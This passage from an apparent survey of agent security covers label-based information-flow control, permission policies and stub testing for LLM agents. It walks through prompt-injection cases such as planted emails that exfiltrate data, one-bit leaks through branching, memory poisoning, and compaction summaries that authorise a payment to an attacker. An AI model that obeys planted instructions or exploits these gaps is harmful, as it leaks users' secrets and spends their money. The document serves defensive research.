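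4. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the event details from MAIL in the format the calendar tool expects. The application stores them as EVENT, which is also untrusted.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with EVENT as the argument, and the permission layer checks the call before it runs.

Under the strict action policy, the last call fails because the decision to make it depended on an untrusted answer and because EVENT is itself untrusted. Costa and colleagues would accept the untrusted answer because a yes or no carries at most one bit of information and is unlikely to contain a working attack. To succeed, the call also needs a policy that doesn't require trusted arguments. Whoever writes the policy chooses whether to make these two relaxations, and the mathematics doesn't show that they are safe for a particular application.

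An attacker who wrote one of the emails can still make the assistant create a false event or miss a real one, and can influence an event's date and participants. But the planner never receives a planted instruction to fetch the price list, because the only untrusted content that reaches it is "yes".

The label doesn't record how many answers the planner has inspected. The join of two yes-or-no types is still yes or no, so a conversation with 20 such answers has the same type as one with a single answer. Yet 20 answers can distinguish about a million cases. A small answer can also have a large effect. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose among scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. An attacker who wants the email forwarded only needs the model to choose that option, though the confidentiality policy can still limit who receives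 the email.

The planner that Costa and colleagues tested didn't enforce answer types, because most of the test tasks didn't need it. The case for accepting restricted answers therefore rests on the design argument.

### What explicit secrecy guarantees

Information can leak in two ways. In an explicit flow, the data itself moves, for example when a model copies or summarises a secret in an outgoing message. In an implicit flow, the secret affects which action the agent takes. For example, if a program sends "1" when a secret price is above 100 and "0" otherwise, the recipient learns whether the price is above 100 even though neither message contains it.

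FIDES aims for a property called explicit secrecy, which covers only explicit flows. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are two versions of the data that the agent's tools can reach, with the same public contents but different secrets. Let g be the combined effect on the data of the sequence of actions the agent takes when run on d₁. Explicit secrecy requires g(d₁) and g(d₂) to have the same public contents. This means that if the actions stay fixed, changing the secrets doesn't affect anything an attacker can observe.

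With the secrets in d₂, however, the agent might have taken different actions, and explicit secrecy doesn't compare the two sequences. A stronger property called noninterference does, by requiring everything the attacker observes to be independent of the secrets. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since it would essentially prevent an agent from using a publicly visible tool after calling any tool that might read secrets. For example, the mail assistant couldn't send another email after opening the employee's private calendar. Web browsers and TaintDroid, a system for tracking private data on phones, make the same compromise as FIDES. The definition of explicit secrecy also treats the model as deterministic and ignores timing and the size of network packets.

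A small change to the meeting task lets information leak in this way. Suppose one of the three emails is a confidential message from a colleague. The quarantined model reads all three together to produce ANSWER, so the outsider's email could make ANSWER's yes or no depend on what the colleague wrote. Before inspecting ANSWER, the planner has the quarantined model extract the event details from the outsider's email alone, and the application stores them as EVENT, which the outsider is allowed to read. The planner then inspects ANSWER and, if it is yes, calls a calendar tool that sends invitations. An invitation to the outsider passes the confidentiality policy, and the outsider learns one bit about the colleague's message from whether it arrives. In the original order of calls, EVENT would have inherited ANSWER's label, and the policy would have blocked the invitation.

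The labels are correct throughout. The employee is the only permitted reader of ANSWER, but the confidentiality policy applies to the data in the invitation, not to the planner's reason for sending it. Querying each email separately would remove this leak, because the outsider's text and the colleague's message would never be in the same prompt.

### Machine-checked verdicts on dual-LLM agents

Dongol proves that a leak of this kind can occur, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Claude models helped generate the proofs, which shouldn't weaken them because Isabelle checked each one. But a proof is only useful if its definitions describe the real system well.

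The criterion is relative security. It compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and permission layer, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can't use it to distinguish any secrets that the reference agent keeps indistinguishable. The criterion therefore allows disclosures that are part of the task and counts only the leaks that a prompt attack adds. It doesn't cover attacks that make the agent take a harmful action without revealing anything.

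Three of the agents Dongol analyses use the dual LLM pattern. Each reads the user's private notes and an email from the attacker, then calls a quarantined model to produce an answer based on both.

**Untagged Dual LLM** has no labels, and its plan sends the answer to the attacker as a reply. The attacker's email makes the quarantined model quote the notes in that answer, so the secret leaks through the planned reply without an extra tool call.

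**Tagged Dual LLM** adds labels in the style of CaMeL, which also tracks where values come from. The notes are labelled private, so the answer is too, and the permission layer refuses to send it. Dongol proves that this is secure whatever the quarantined model does. However, the permission layer also refuses the honest reply, so the attacker receives nothing in either case. The proof also assumes that the attacker can't see refused requests. An error message could reveal the notes if it included the refused reply, but not if it named only the tool.

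**Tagged Branch** has the same labels and permission layer, but its plan sends the attacker a "1" or a "0" depending on the answer, instead of the answer itself. Both numbers are fixed in the plan and therefore public, so either message passes the check. If the attacker makes the quarantined model answer 1 exactly when the notes contain 1, the message reveals whether they do. The reference agent's answer depends only on the email, so it reveals nothing about the notes. Dongol proves that Tagged Branch is insecure both against an attacker who sees only the messages and against one who also sees their timing.

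The result doesn't carry over to FIDES unchanged. If a FIDES planner inspected a private answer and then wrote "1" itself, the "1" would inherit the answer's label and fail the confidentiality policy. But values stored in variables keep their own labels, so a planner could still reveal the answer by choosing between two public variables, as with the meeting invitation. Each such choice reveals up to one bit, so an agent that makes many of them can reveal much more.

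CaMeL has a strict mode, meant to close this channel, that also labels values with the conditions that led to them. Dongol leaves this mode to future work, so there is no result on whether it works.

Dongol also compares relative security with older criteria, using Tagged Branch and the earlier example of an assistant authorised to send out its user's calendar.

| Criterion | Authorised calendar reply | Tagged Branch |
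|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Fails | Fails |
| Explicit secrecy | Fails | Passes |
| Relative security | Passes | Fails |

Explicit secrecy gives the less useful verdict in both cases, since the authorised reply fails and the leak passes. Adding readers to the calendar's label is an easy fix for the calendar reply. Tagged Branch is harder to fix because every message label is already correct.

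### Who assigns the first label

The application can calculate later labels, but someone has to decide the first ones. Costa and colleagues assume that data arrives with a label or that software can infer one. Their test environment had no labels, so they wrapped each tool in code that added labels as the tool read data. For an email, they took the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, although they acknowledge that someone may have shared the email more widely.

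For integrity, they marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the test suite used it. This is a fair way to test enforcement when the labels are right, but the developer of a real application doesn't know which fields attackers will use. Some labels could come from existing infrastructure. For example, mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, and outsiders can't alter certain timestamps. But an authenticated address only shows who sent a message, and a colleague can forward a stranger's text.

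One banking task shows how hard these decisions can be. The user asked the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. The application hid the untrusted subject lines from the planner but showed it the amounts and dates, which were labelled as trusted. The planner treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password without violating any policy. But whoever makes a payment chooses its amount, so if the list included payments from strangers, a stranger could trigger the password change through data labelled as trusted.

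FIDES also trusts the user's messages and the tool descriptions by default. As Narisetty and colleagues warned, pasted text can make the trusted label on a message wrong. FIDES also labels the messages public by default, so a confidential figure that the employee types into her request could go to anyone unless the application gives it a stricter label. Dongol instead treats descriptions from a malicious tool server as untrusted text, and proves that they can cause a leak if there is no permission layer. Wang and colleagues found that most research also trusts the reference databases from which agents retrieve documents, though an outsider may have written some of those documents.

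Wang and colleagues describe several systems that assign integrity labels by using an LLM to judge whether an action came from the user's prompt. Costa and colleagues suggest that a detector might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted, but caution that relying on the detector's estimates can dilute the guarantee. If the detector misses an attack, the upgrade removes the label that would have contained it, and every later check can work correctly and still allow the harmful action.

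### What a missing label does

In FIDES, a label on one part of a tool result also covers everything nested inside it, so a part with a blank label takes the label above it. If there is no label above it either, the outcome depends on the developer's code.

FIDES calculates a result's label from the call, its arguments and the stored data that the tool reads. The obvious implementation of this rule would be dangerous if a developer added a web-search tool but forgot to declare that it reads untrusted pages. The pages would contribute no label, and the join of no labels is the bottom of the lattice, which is trusted and public. If the conversation was trusted before the search, the result would count as trusted too. The planner would then read the whole page, including any planted instruction, and the action policy would permit whatever consequential call it made next. Nothing in the application's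 behaviour would alert the developer to the missing declaration.

Default denial suggests the opposite rule, which is to treat unlabelled data as untrusted and let nobody outside the current session read it. A forgotten label would then block legitimate tasks, but that would give the developer a reason to find the mistake.

Labels also have to persist in storage. If the assistant saves a note based on a stranger's email, the note should still be untrusted when a later session loads it. Dongol models a reported attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory where this protection was missing. A web page made the assistant save an instruction. When a new session loaded that memory, the permission layer treated it as part of the session, so the instruction could leak the user's next message through the address of an image. If loading the memory counts as reading untrusted data, the permission layer withdraws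 the tools for loading images and saving memories, and Dongol's security theorem applies again.

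## Formal proof: permission rules checked before each tool call

A permission layer can use labels to allow or refuse a tool call based on the data behind it. It can instead allow only the calls on a list of those the task needs, which requires no labels. However, a list written before the assistant opens the mail will often be wrong. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the list and revise it during the task, while ordinary code determines whether a revision can take effect without approval.

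### Matching a call against the rules

Each rule in a Progent policy names a tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, an upper limit or a text pattern. When the agent proposes a call, code checks the forbid rules for that tool first and blocks the call if one matches. Otherwise the call runs only if it meets all the conditions of an allow rule, so default denial covers a tool's arguments as well as the tool itself. When a call is blocked, the agent normally gets an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so it can try something else.

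In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email.

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email, with the sender and subject fixed.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to her account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy model proposes three new tools: one to read mail, one to look up Slack details and one to post a Slack message. This revision needs approval, and gets it.
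3. The lookup returns the user's Slack handle, alice. The model proposes allowing Slack messages only if the recipient is alice, with any text. This revision takes effect automatically.
4. The agent reads the last 20 emails. One contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address, and the agent tries to do so. No rule allows the email-sending tool, so the call fails.
5. The agent posts the summary to alice. The call matches the Slack rule and runs.

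The planted email might have fooled the policy model as well as the agent. The policy model would then have proposed a rule that allows sending email, and that revision would have needed approval.

### Narrowing and expansion

Progent classifies revisions with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A revised policy P′ is a narrowing if

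A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. For each tool, the solver searches for arguments that P′ allows and P does not. If there are none, the revision takes effect at once.

A revision that both adds and removes calls is therefore an expansion, even if it removes far more than it adds. Suppose the model proposes dropping the mail-reading tool and changing the Slack recipient from alice to bob. The solver finds a new call, a message to bob, so the whole revision waits for approval. If the approver refuses, the algorithm keeps the old policy, including the permission to read mail. The formal definition and the enforcement algorithm both cover this case. The paper's overview wouldn't, because it defines an expansion more loosely, as a "strictly larger" set of calls.

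The approver can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a setting that accepts or refuses every expansion. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, 6% of revisions needed approval. Most published scores come from runs that approved every expansion, to simulate a careless user. Those scores measure how well the model writes rules and are of little use for estimating the protection a careful approver would add.

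### Monotonic confinement and its limits

Between approvals, the sets of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker completely controls what the policy model writes during the task, because the solver checks every revision.

The property doesn't cover harm done with calls the policy already allows. The Slack rule doesn't restrict the message text, so a planted email could still put a false statement in the summary. A shopping agent could buy the attacker's product instead of a better one, using the purchase call the user wanted. Shi and colleagues exclude these attacks from their scope, along with attacks that affect only the agent's written answer.

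They treat narrowing as safe because it only removes permissions, but it can remove the wrong ones. After step 2 of the example, the policy allows a Slack message to anyone. If an attacker could influence the next revision, that revision might restrict the recipient to the attacker's handle. The solver would class this as a narrowing and apply it automatically, leaving the agent able to message only the attacker. Monotonic confinement would still hold, since the policy already allowed that message. The approver could have prevented this at step 2 by rejecting a Slack rule with no fixed recipient.

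The first policy needs similar care because every later narrowing starts from it. The model writes it from the user's request and the tool descriptions, both of which Progent treats as trusted. A vague request can produce broad rules, and the proof doesn't limit how broad they can be.

An organisation can also put its own fixed rules ahead of the model's. Any call those rules forbid stays forbidden whatever the model writes. The paper also claims that the combined policies allow nothing beyond what the fixed rules allow. Its procedure doesn't achieve this, because when no fixed rule matches a call, the procedure passes the call to the model's policy, which may allow it.

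### Conflux: checking everyone who influenced the action

Progent derives an agent's permissions from the user's request. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, take them from the access-control system that an organisation already uses to record who may do what. Let D be the set of people whose data reached the model or the action's sensitive arguments. Conflux permits an action a only if D is known and not empty, and

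for every person u in D, u has permission to perform a.

Other agents can count as people here, and a document counts through its recorded author.

Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in a report that Ben wrote. The report supplies only that value and doesn't affect which tool or record the agent uses. Once the agent has read it, both Ava and Ben have influenced the update, so Conflux checks both people's permissions. If both are allowed to edit customer records, the update goes ahead with Ben's value. If Ben is only allowed to read them, Conflux blocks the update, even though Ava could make the same change by hand. The decision is the same whether Ben's report is honest or contains a prompt attack, because the rule doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

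Conflux treats trust as specific to each action. It can let Ben influence a customer record but not a payment, whereas FIDES would give his report a single integrity label.

For the mail assistant, the rule is as restrictive as strict least privilege because once the assistant has read the supplier's email, it can't create Thursday's calendar entry, since the supplier has no permissions at the company. Changing the order of work can help, because each new person in D can only remove permissions. The assistant could create a reminder the employee dictated and only then open any mail, or it could read an email in an isolated branch that doesn't affect its other actions. Neither approach helps if the calendar entry has to contain the supplier's proposed time.

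Conflux's main guarantee also doesn't cover the email that would contain the price list. Conflux treats messages as disclosures, and separate checks on visibility and consent must control those. It also has separate rules for an action's arguments, because permission to perform the action doesn't establish that its recipient or amount is safe.

### The theorem and its five assumptions

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt define privilege escalation as an action influenced by someone who lacks permission for it. They prove that Conflux admits no such action if five assumptions hold:

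1. Every action the rule covers goes through Conflux, and runs only if the permission check and all the separate checks allow it.
2. The provenance records are accurate. They include every input that influenced the action, even one that only affected the choice of tool or recipient, and they identify who supplied it. Copied data keeps its original authors.
3. The running software applies the rule as written.
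4. The action that runs is the one Conflux checked, and Conflux repeats the check against current permissions immediately before it runs.
5. The set of people behind the action is known and not empty.

If I is the set of people who actually influenced the action, the second assumption gives I ⊆ D. The rule requires everyone in D to have permission, so everyone in I has it too. The other assumptions ensure that the software enforces this rule on the action that runs.

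The main difficulty is keeping accurate provenance. If Ava copies an outsider's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as its author, the outsider is missing from D. A less obvious failure can occur when an attacker controls a mail gateway. The attacker could deliver a genuine message from a colleague but hold back a later one that contradicts it. The message the agent reads would have the correct author, but the attacker would have influenced the result without appearing in any record.

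The theorem does not cover utility. The available AgentDojo runs only read data, so they don't test whether Conflux stops a harmful action. Conflux's two evaluators examine small formal models instead of a deployed application.

Progent limits how the set of allowed calls changes during a task, and Conflux limits who may influence each action, so neither guarantee implies the other. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission systems such as Progent are hard to compare because the field has no shared formal foundation. It proposes a foundation borrowed from cryptography, with one test for whether a system behaves as expected without an attacker and another for whether it resists an attacker with stated capabilities. Conflux's theorem addresses resistance to an attacker, but not whether the system behaves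 as expected without one.

### Why text alone is not enough

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also argue that a permission system needs information from outside the text. Two runs of an agent can have the same request and an identical document, written in the first run by someone with permission for the requested action and in the second by an attacker without it. A deterministic defence whose only input is the text must make the same decision in both runs. Allowing the action would permit an unauthorised one in the second run, while refusing it would block legitimate work in the first.

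They conclude that such a defence can't guarantee confinement. It can if it always refuses, so the argument shows that it can't both guarantee confinement and allow the legitimate action. The defence lacks information about who wrote the document. An application can record this, but a model can't reliably infer it from the words.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, extend the argument to defences that make random choices and to forgeries that are close but imperfect. Take a record that contains a value such as an account number. Let p(genuine) be the probability that a text-only defence permits a sensitive call using that value when a legitimate source wrote the record, and p(forged) the probability when an attacker wrote it. They prove that

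p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ TV.

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how well anyone could distinguish genuine from forged records by their text. It ranges from 0, if the two kinds of text follow the same distribution, to 1, if they never overlap. With a distance of 0.1, a defence that accepts 90% of genuine records must also accept at least 80% of forged ones.

The bound hardly restricts a defence against planted instructions, because genuine invoices rarely contain commands addressed to a language model. It restricts a defence against false account numbers more, because genuine invoices do contain account numbers and an attacker can write a false one in exactly the same format.

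### Where each argument came from

Progent's Slack rule checks that the recipient is alice, but not where the agent got the name. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks both the source and the value immediately before each call. Before making its two checks, the system freezes the arguments and compares them with values the agent has already received to record where each argument came from.

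The path check builds a graph that links each argument to its source and to the proposed action. It looks for a route from untrusted content or a secret to an unsafe effect. If one exists, the check finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that the software can cut to break the route, which often means blocking the call.

The authority check compares the call's effects with permissions that code has compiled from the user's authenticated request. Each permission restricts the purpose, resource, arguments and budget, sets an expiry, and limits how many times one component may pass it to another. Text written by a model can't create or widen a permission.

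PACE's guarantee applies to a certified version in which the final call must satisfy both checks. The guarantee doesn't cover hidden effects inside a tool. It also doesn't cover strings the model has recomposed, because the software may no longer match them to their source.

The guarantee doesn't cover everything the tested system does, because all the experiments use a different version. That version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the authority check accepts it, and can apply a prepared repair without checking the result again. It can also release a reversible, low-impact call that exceeds the user's authority or budget.

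The restored calls matter because the path check alone greatly reduces utility. In a trial of the components on a subset of AgentDojo tasks with the model Qwen-3.8-27B, utility was 76.8% with no defence, 13.6% with the path check alone and 67.2% with the full tested system. The certified version would not restore the calls that the path check blocks, so its utility would probably be low too.

Li and colleagues also ran a small test with an attacker who revised attacks after seeing the outcomes, using up to 50 runs per target. The attacker achieved none of 30 actions outside the user's authority, compared with 21 of 30 against an undefended agent. With only 30 targets, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate extends to 11.4%.

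In two related systems, the rules specify where an argument's value may come from. In *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a model that reads only trusted input chooses the permitted sources for each sensitive argument, such as the user's request, an authenticated source the user named, or protected records like a log of past transactions. Code then requires the complete value to appear in text from a permitted source. For example, if a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in Alice's email, a stranger can use "Alice" as a display name but can't forge her authenticated sender identity.

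*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives an example in which an agent calls the right tool with a value from the wrong source. A hotel listing contains a false flight code, and the agent passes it to the flight-booking tool. The paper's system, AuthGraph, uses the user's prompt to derive a rule that flight codes must come from the flight search, so the booking fails. The false code would pass if the attacker had planted it in the flight search results, a case the paper excludes.

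### When the application summarises the conversation

Progent, PACE and ROPE all base permissions on the user's request, so the application has to know which words are the user's. This becomes difficult in a long conversation because, as the context window fills up, the application replaces the earlier turns with a model-written summary, a step known as compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both agents inserted the summary as a user message every time.

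In the banking example, a user asks about her spending in March. One transaction contains a planted instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer because her request doesn't involve a payment. The application then summarises the conversation, and the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Although every component works as designed, Progent treats the summary as the user's latest request and writes a new policy that allows one transfer, to the attacker's account.

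Progent's own software avoids this problem by writing its initial policy once per session, but that policy can't adapt to later requests. In sessions with two tasks and no attack, agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy and in 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request. Fei and colleagues therefore used a new policy for each request in their attack tests. The first test used AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and an older model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the summaries. After compaction, the attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without it.

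The newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, were better at labelling planted instructions. They marked them as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number or other identifier. They did much worse when the attacker planted plain data instead of instructions. In one test, the user gave her landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice and included a different account number. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The policy written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when GPT-4o wrote the policy and in 59% when GPT-5.5 did. Policies written from the user's own messages never allowed it.

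In the proposed fix, the agent still reads the summary, but the policy model receives only the user's messages, copied unchanged. The application attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives, which prevents forgery. It also records the order of the messages, so an attacker can't replay an old one, and their number, so an attacker can't remove a later cancellation. If any check fails, the application installs a policy that allows no calls.

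Fei and colleagues prove that the policy model then receives either the user's complete messages or nothing. An attacker can stop the work but can't influence the policy written for a request. The proof assumes that the agent can't access the cryptographic keys, and it counts text the user pastes as her own. It also doesn't protect a user who asks the agent to pay whatever account an invoice names. The application would have to authenticate the source of the invoice, because the bound on text-only defences still applies.

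They tested the fix in 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes. No attack succeeded while the agent read the summary, whereas 7 succeeded without the fix. The agent completed 19 of the 40 tasks when the summary arrived as a tool result, 26 when it worked only from the user's messages, and 27 in the original uncompacted run. One attack succeeded when the agent worked only from the user's messages, and the same attack had succeeded before compaction.

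OpenAI uses a simpler method in Codex. Since 15 October 2026, the component that reviews actions has attributed summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues built a filter on the same principle. The filter worked as well as their own design inside a single running program, but it accepted old user messages replayed through files the agent could edit.

### Passing identity and permissions between calls

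The same confusion can occur when one agent delegates work to another. In the 78 Claude Code transcripts of delegated work that Fei and colleagues examined, the second agent's first user message was a prompt written by the first agent. If the second agent derived its permissions from that message, text planted in the first agent's context could affect those permissions. The user's original messages therefore need to be passed along with the task, in a form the second agent's permission layer can verify.

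Passing along the user's session credential shows that the request belongs to the employee, but not what she asked for. If the mail assistant's writer has that credential, it can do anything she can do in the connected systems. The application could instead issue a credential with limits like those in PACE, allowing one message to the supplier's address within ten minutes and no transfer to another component. A writer following a planted instruction then couldn't send the message to the outsider or send a second one.

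Progent can also apply one policy to a whole group of agents or give each agent its own. Shi and colleagues tested one policy shared by seven agents that worked for the same user. A shared policy prevents one agent from gaining permissions by asking another, but it doesn't distinguish between the agents. In the mail assistant, a rule that lets the writer send email would let the reader send it too, if the reader had the tool. Separate policies fit least privilege better, and Shi and colleagues recommend them when agents work for different users or need very different permissions.

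When one component passes a permission to another, the new permission shouldn't be broader than the old one. PACE includes this among the nine conditions in its authority check. Conflux's design records who granted a permission, who received it, and which operation, resource and argument it covers. A grant can expire or be limited to one use, and the issuer can revoke it. Such a grant could solve the problem with Ben's report, since Ava could give him permission to set the status of that one customer record, and the update would then pass.

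So far, Conflux supports such grants only in its formal models. The running system rejects delegation, and the theorem covers only permissions already in the organisation's access-control system. PACE's specification includes single-use credentials with records that survive a crash, but the software that Li and colleagues tested doesn't implement them.

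## Software checks: testing the permission layer without a model

Software may do less than its design describes, and PACE's missing credentials are one example of this common problem. A permission layer is ordinary code, so developers can look for such gaps without a language model. They replace the model with a stub, a short script that always requests a forbidden action, and check whether the action happens.

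### Why a stub tests more than a live model

A live model may refuse an attack before the permission layer has anything to check. In *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which tests a permission check for robots controlled by language models, Claude refused many of the attacks, so only 23 forbidden actions reached the check in two experiments. The check blocked all 23. With Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, five of the six attack types reached the check in every repetition.

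Replaying saved model outputs has a similar weakness. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) reports no unauthorised effects in 16 situations where the agent had no right to publish. But the saved outputs contained a request to publish in only six of them, so only those six tested the permission check. A stub that always made the request would have tested it in all 16.

In *KedgeFlow*, He and Yu (2026) use a stub to test a gateway between agents and a company's infrastructure. They note that this measures the gateway, not any model's attack success rate. A scripted planner also makes enforcement the only difference between two runs, which is why *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses one alongside a small language model.

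For the mail assistant, a test has four steps:

1. Set the labels, permissions and stored data.
2. Replace the writer with a stub that returns a fixed tool call.
3. Run the application's real code from there, with a mock mail server in place of the real one.
4. Compare the decision, and whatever the mock server received, with the expected result.

The test has to inspect the server because a refusal doesn't always stop the call. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) warns that an agent framework might log the refusal as an error and run the tool anyway.

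Buckley and Schroeder de Witt separate three questions that people often confuse. A model benchmark tests whether the model resists attacks, a system-level evaluator tests whether the declared design satisfies its property whatever the model requests, and a policy audit checks whether the access policy matches what the organisation intended. None of these establishes that the running code follows the design, but stub tests can at least find cases where it doesn't.

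### Twenty-four cases for the mail assistant

Suppose the developer adds a file-sharing tool, so the writer can now send mail, send calendar invitations and share files. Each call names a recipient. The decision to make the call is labeled trusted or untrusted, the employee's permission for it is active or withdrawn, and the recipient's address comes from her address book or from incoming mail. With three actions, that gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 cases.

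The expected results should come from a written policy, because results copied from the code would reproduce its mistakes. The policy here has four rules:

- Every call needs a live permission.
- Mail may go only to an address from the address book.
- A calendar invitation needs a trusted decision or an address from the address book.
- Sharing a file needs both.

| Tool | Decision label | Permission | Recipient from | Expected |
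|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send mail | Trusted | Live | Address book | Allow |
| Send mail | Untrusted | Live | Address book | Allow |
| Send mail | Untrusted | Live | Incoming mail | Deny |
| Send mail | Trusted | Withdrawn | Address book | Deny |
| Calendar invitation | Trusted | Live | Incoming mail | Allow |
| Calendar invitation | Untrusted | Live | Incoming mail | Deny |
| Share file | Trusted | Live | Address book | Allow |
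| Share file | Untrusted | Live | Address book | Deny |
| Share file | Trusted | Live | Incoming mail | Deny |
| Share file | Untrusted | Withdrawn | Incoming mail | Deny |

The third row is the price-list attack. Across the full matrix, the policy allows six cases and denies 18, so a broken permission layer that refused everything would still pass three-quarters of the tests. The six allowed cases are needed to catch it. *Ajar* (2026) similarly measures both how many unnecessary calls an existing defence allows, weighted by harm, and how many required calls it allows.

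Some denied cases reveal little. The request in the last row violates three conditions at once, so the layer would still deny it even if two of its checks were broken. If the application lost every untrusted label and treated all decisions as trusted, only two of the 24 results would change: the invitation to an address from incoming mail, and the file shared with someone in the address book. Testers should therefore look at which cases fail, as well as how many.

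The matrix also does not account for what the message contains. Its second row allows a reply to the supplier after the writer has read untrusted mail, and a planted instruction could cause the writer to include the price list in that reply. Labeling the content public or confidential would double the matrix to 48 cases.

### Other routes and unmatched calls

All 24 cases assume the call goes through the permission layer. He and Yu list routes that could bypass it: direct programming interfaces, command-line credentials, remote sessions, subagents, administrative programs and inherited access tokens. A check inside the agent's own process doesn't block these routes. For the mail assistant, the stub could try to send the same message with the mail tool, with a short program, and directly through the mail server using any credential it can find. Every attempt should fail. But the tests cover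 only the routes someone thought of. He and Yu tested three, and they leave the full inventory to whoever deploys the system.

To test default denial, a tester can have the stub call a tool that has no rule, then a tool that has one but with an argument that no rule mentions. The layer should also deny calls when part of it breaks. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy between an agent and its tools that should block a call if it can't identify the agent or can't load or evaluate the policy. To test this, a tester can remove the policy file and have the stub make a request that the layer normally allows.

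### Labels across several calls

Testing whether labels carry over from one call to the next requires a sequence of calls. Each sequence below starts with a stranger's email and ends with the stub requesting an action that the policy forbids for untrusted data.

| Step in between | Test | Fault it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A stub reader returns a fixed, harmless sentence | The code trusts model output, or text that looks safe |
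| Cache | The application first processes a trusted document with the same text as the email | The cache matches on text and returns the trusted label |
| Memory | The application saves a note about the email, restarts and loads it | Storage keeps the text but drops the label |
| Retry | The first tool call times out | The code rebuilds the call without its labels |
| Parallel calls | One reader handles the email and another a trusted document, finishing in either order | The later label replaces the earlier one instead of combining with it |

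Agenra avoids the cache fault by giving every tool result a new identity, even when its content matches an earlier result.

Retries and parallel calls can also let an agent use one permission twice. After a timeout, an agent can't tell whether its message went out, and sending it again may produce a duplicate. KedgeFlow's gateway marks a single-use permission as used before it sends the request, and the permission stays used even if no response arrives. In tests by He and Yu, 6,560 simultaneous attempts were made to claim 82 such permissions, and exactly one attempt succeeded for each permission. In another test, 32 simultaneous calls produced one effect. All the tests ran on one machine against a mock target, so they don't show that a real mail server would send exactly one message.

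### Checking again when the action takes effect

An application may check a permission some time before acting on it. If the employee withdraws her approval in between, the message can still go out. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) was an early study of it in LLM agents. Its defences rewrote prompts, watched for risky sequences of tool calls and merged some tools. On 66 tasks, these defences lowered the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

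In later work, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) requires the component that makes a change to verify the permission in the same indivisible step. He tested this with an approval service and a separate ticket service. Rereading the approval blocked the change if the owner withdrew approval before the application's last check. When she withdrew it just after that check, four of the five setups still made the change, including two that had reread the approval.

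The fifth setup used a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact change. The approval service issues it, and the ticket service uses it up in the same database operation as the change. Each combination of defence and situation gave the same result in all 15 runs, across five models, which supports using a stub for this kind of test. However, a reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the owner withdraws her approval before then.

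An email can't be part of a database operation in this way. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) suggests that the receiving system could instead redeem the permit before it acts. For the mail assistant, that system could be the company's outgoing mail server. The test would pause the application after its first check, withdraw the permission and resume. The mock mail server should then send nothing.

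Another test involves two approvals for changes to the same ticket. Approval 3 is live but covers version 7 of the ticket. Approval 4 covers the current version, 8, but the owner has revoked it. If the code checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version, both checks pass and it makes the change, even though no live approval covers it. Santos-Grueiro requires all the evidence to belong to the same approval.

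These checks can also be too strict. In one set of tests with LangChain, a library for building LLM applications, the policy tied each approval to the whole record, so a change to a field the agent had never read caused refusals. The test suite should therefore also include harmless changes, to confirm that the policy allows them.

### Running the action that was approved

Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. For example, a user approved a command on screen and the product ran it with arguments the screen hadn't shown. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a relevant change, such as a rewrite of the approved script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't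 show how common these faults are.

The tested version of LangChain's approval feature doesn't reread the approval or the outside state when the tool runs. In scripted tests, it made all 14 requested changes, including eight unauthorised ones. With the researcher's checks added, the system refused the unauthorised changes and still made every change that a current approval covered.

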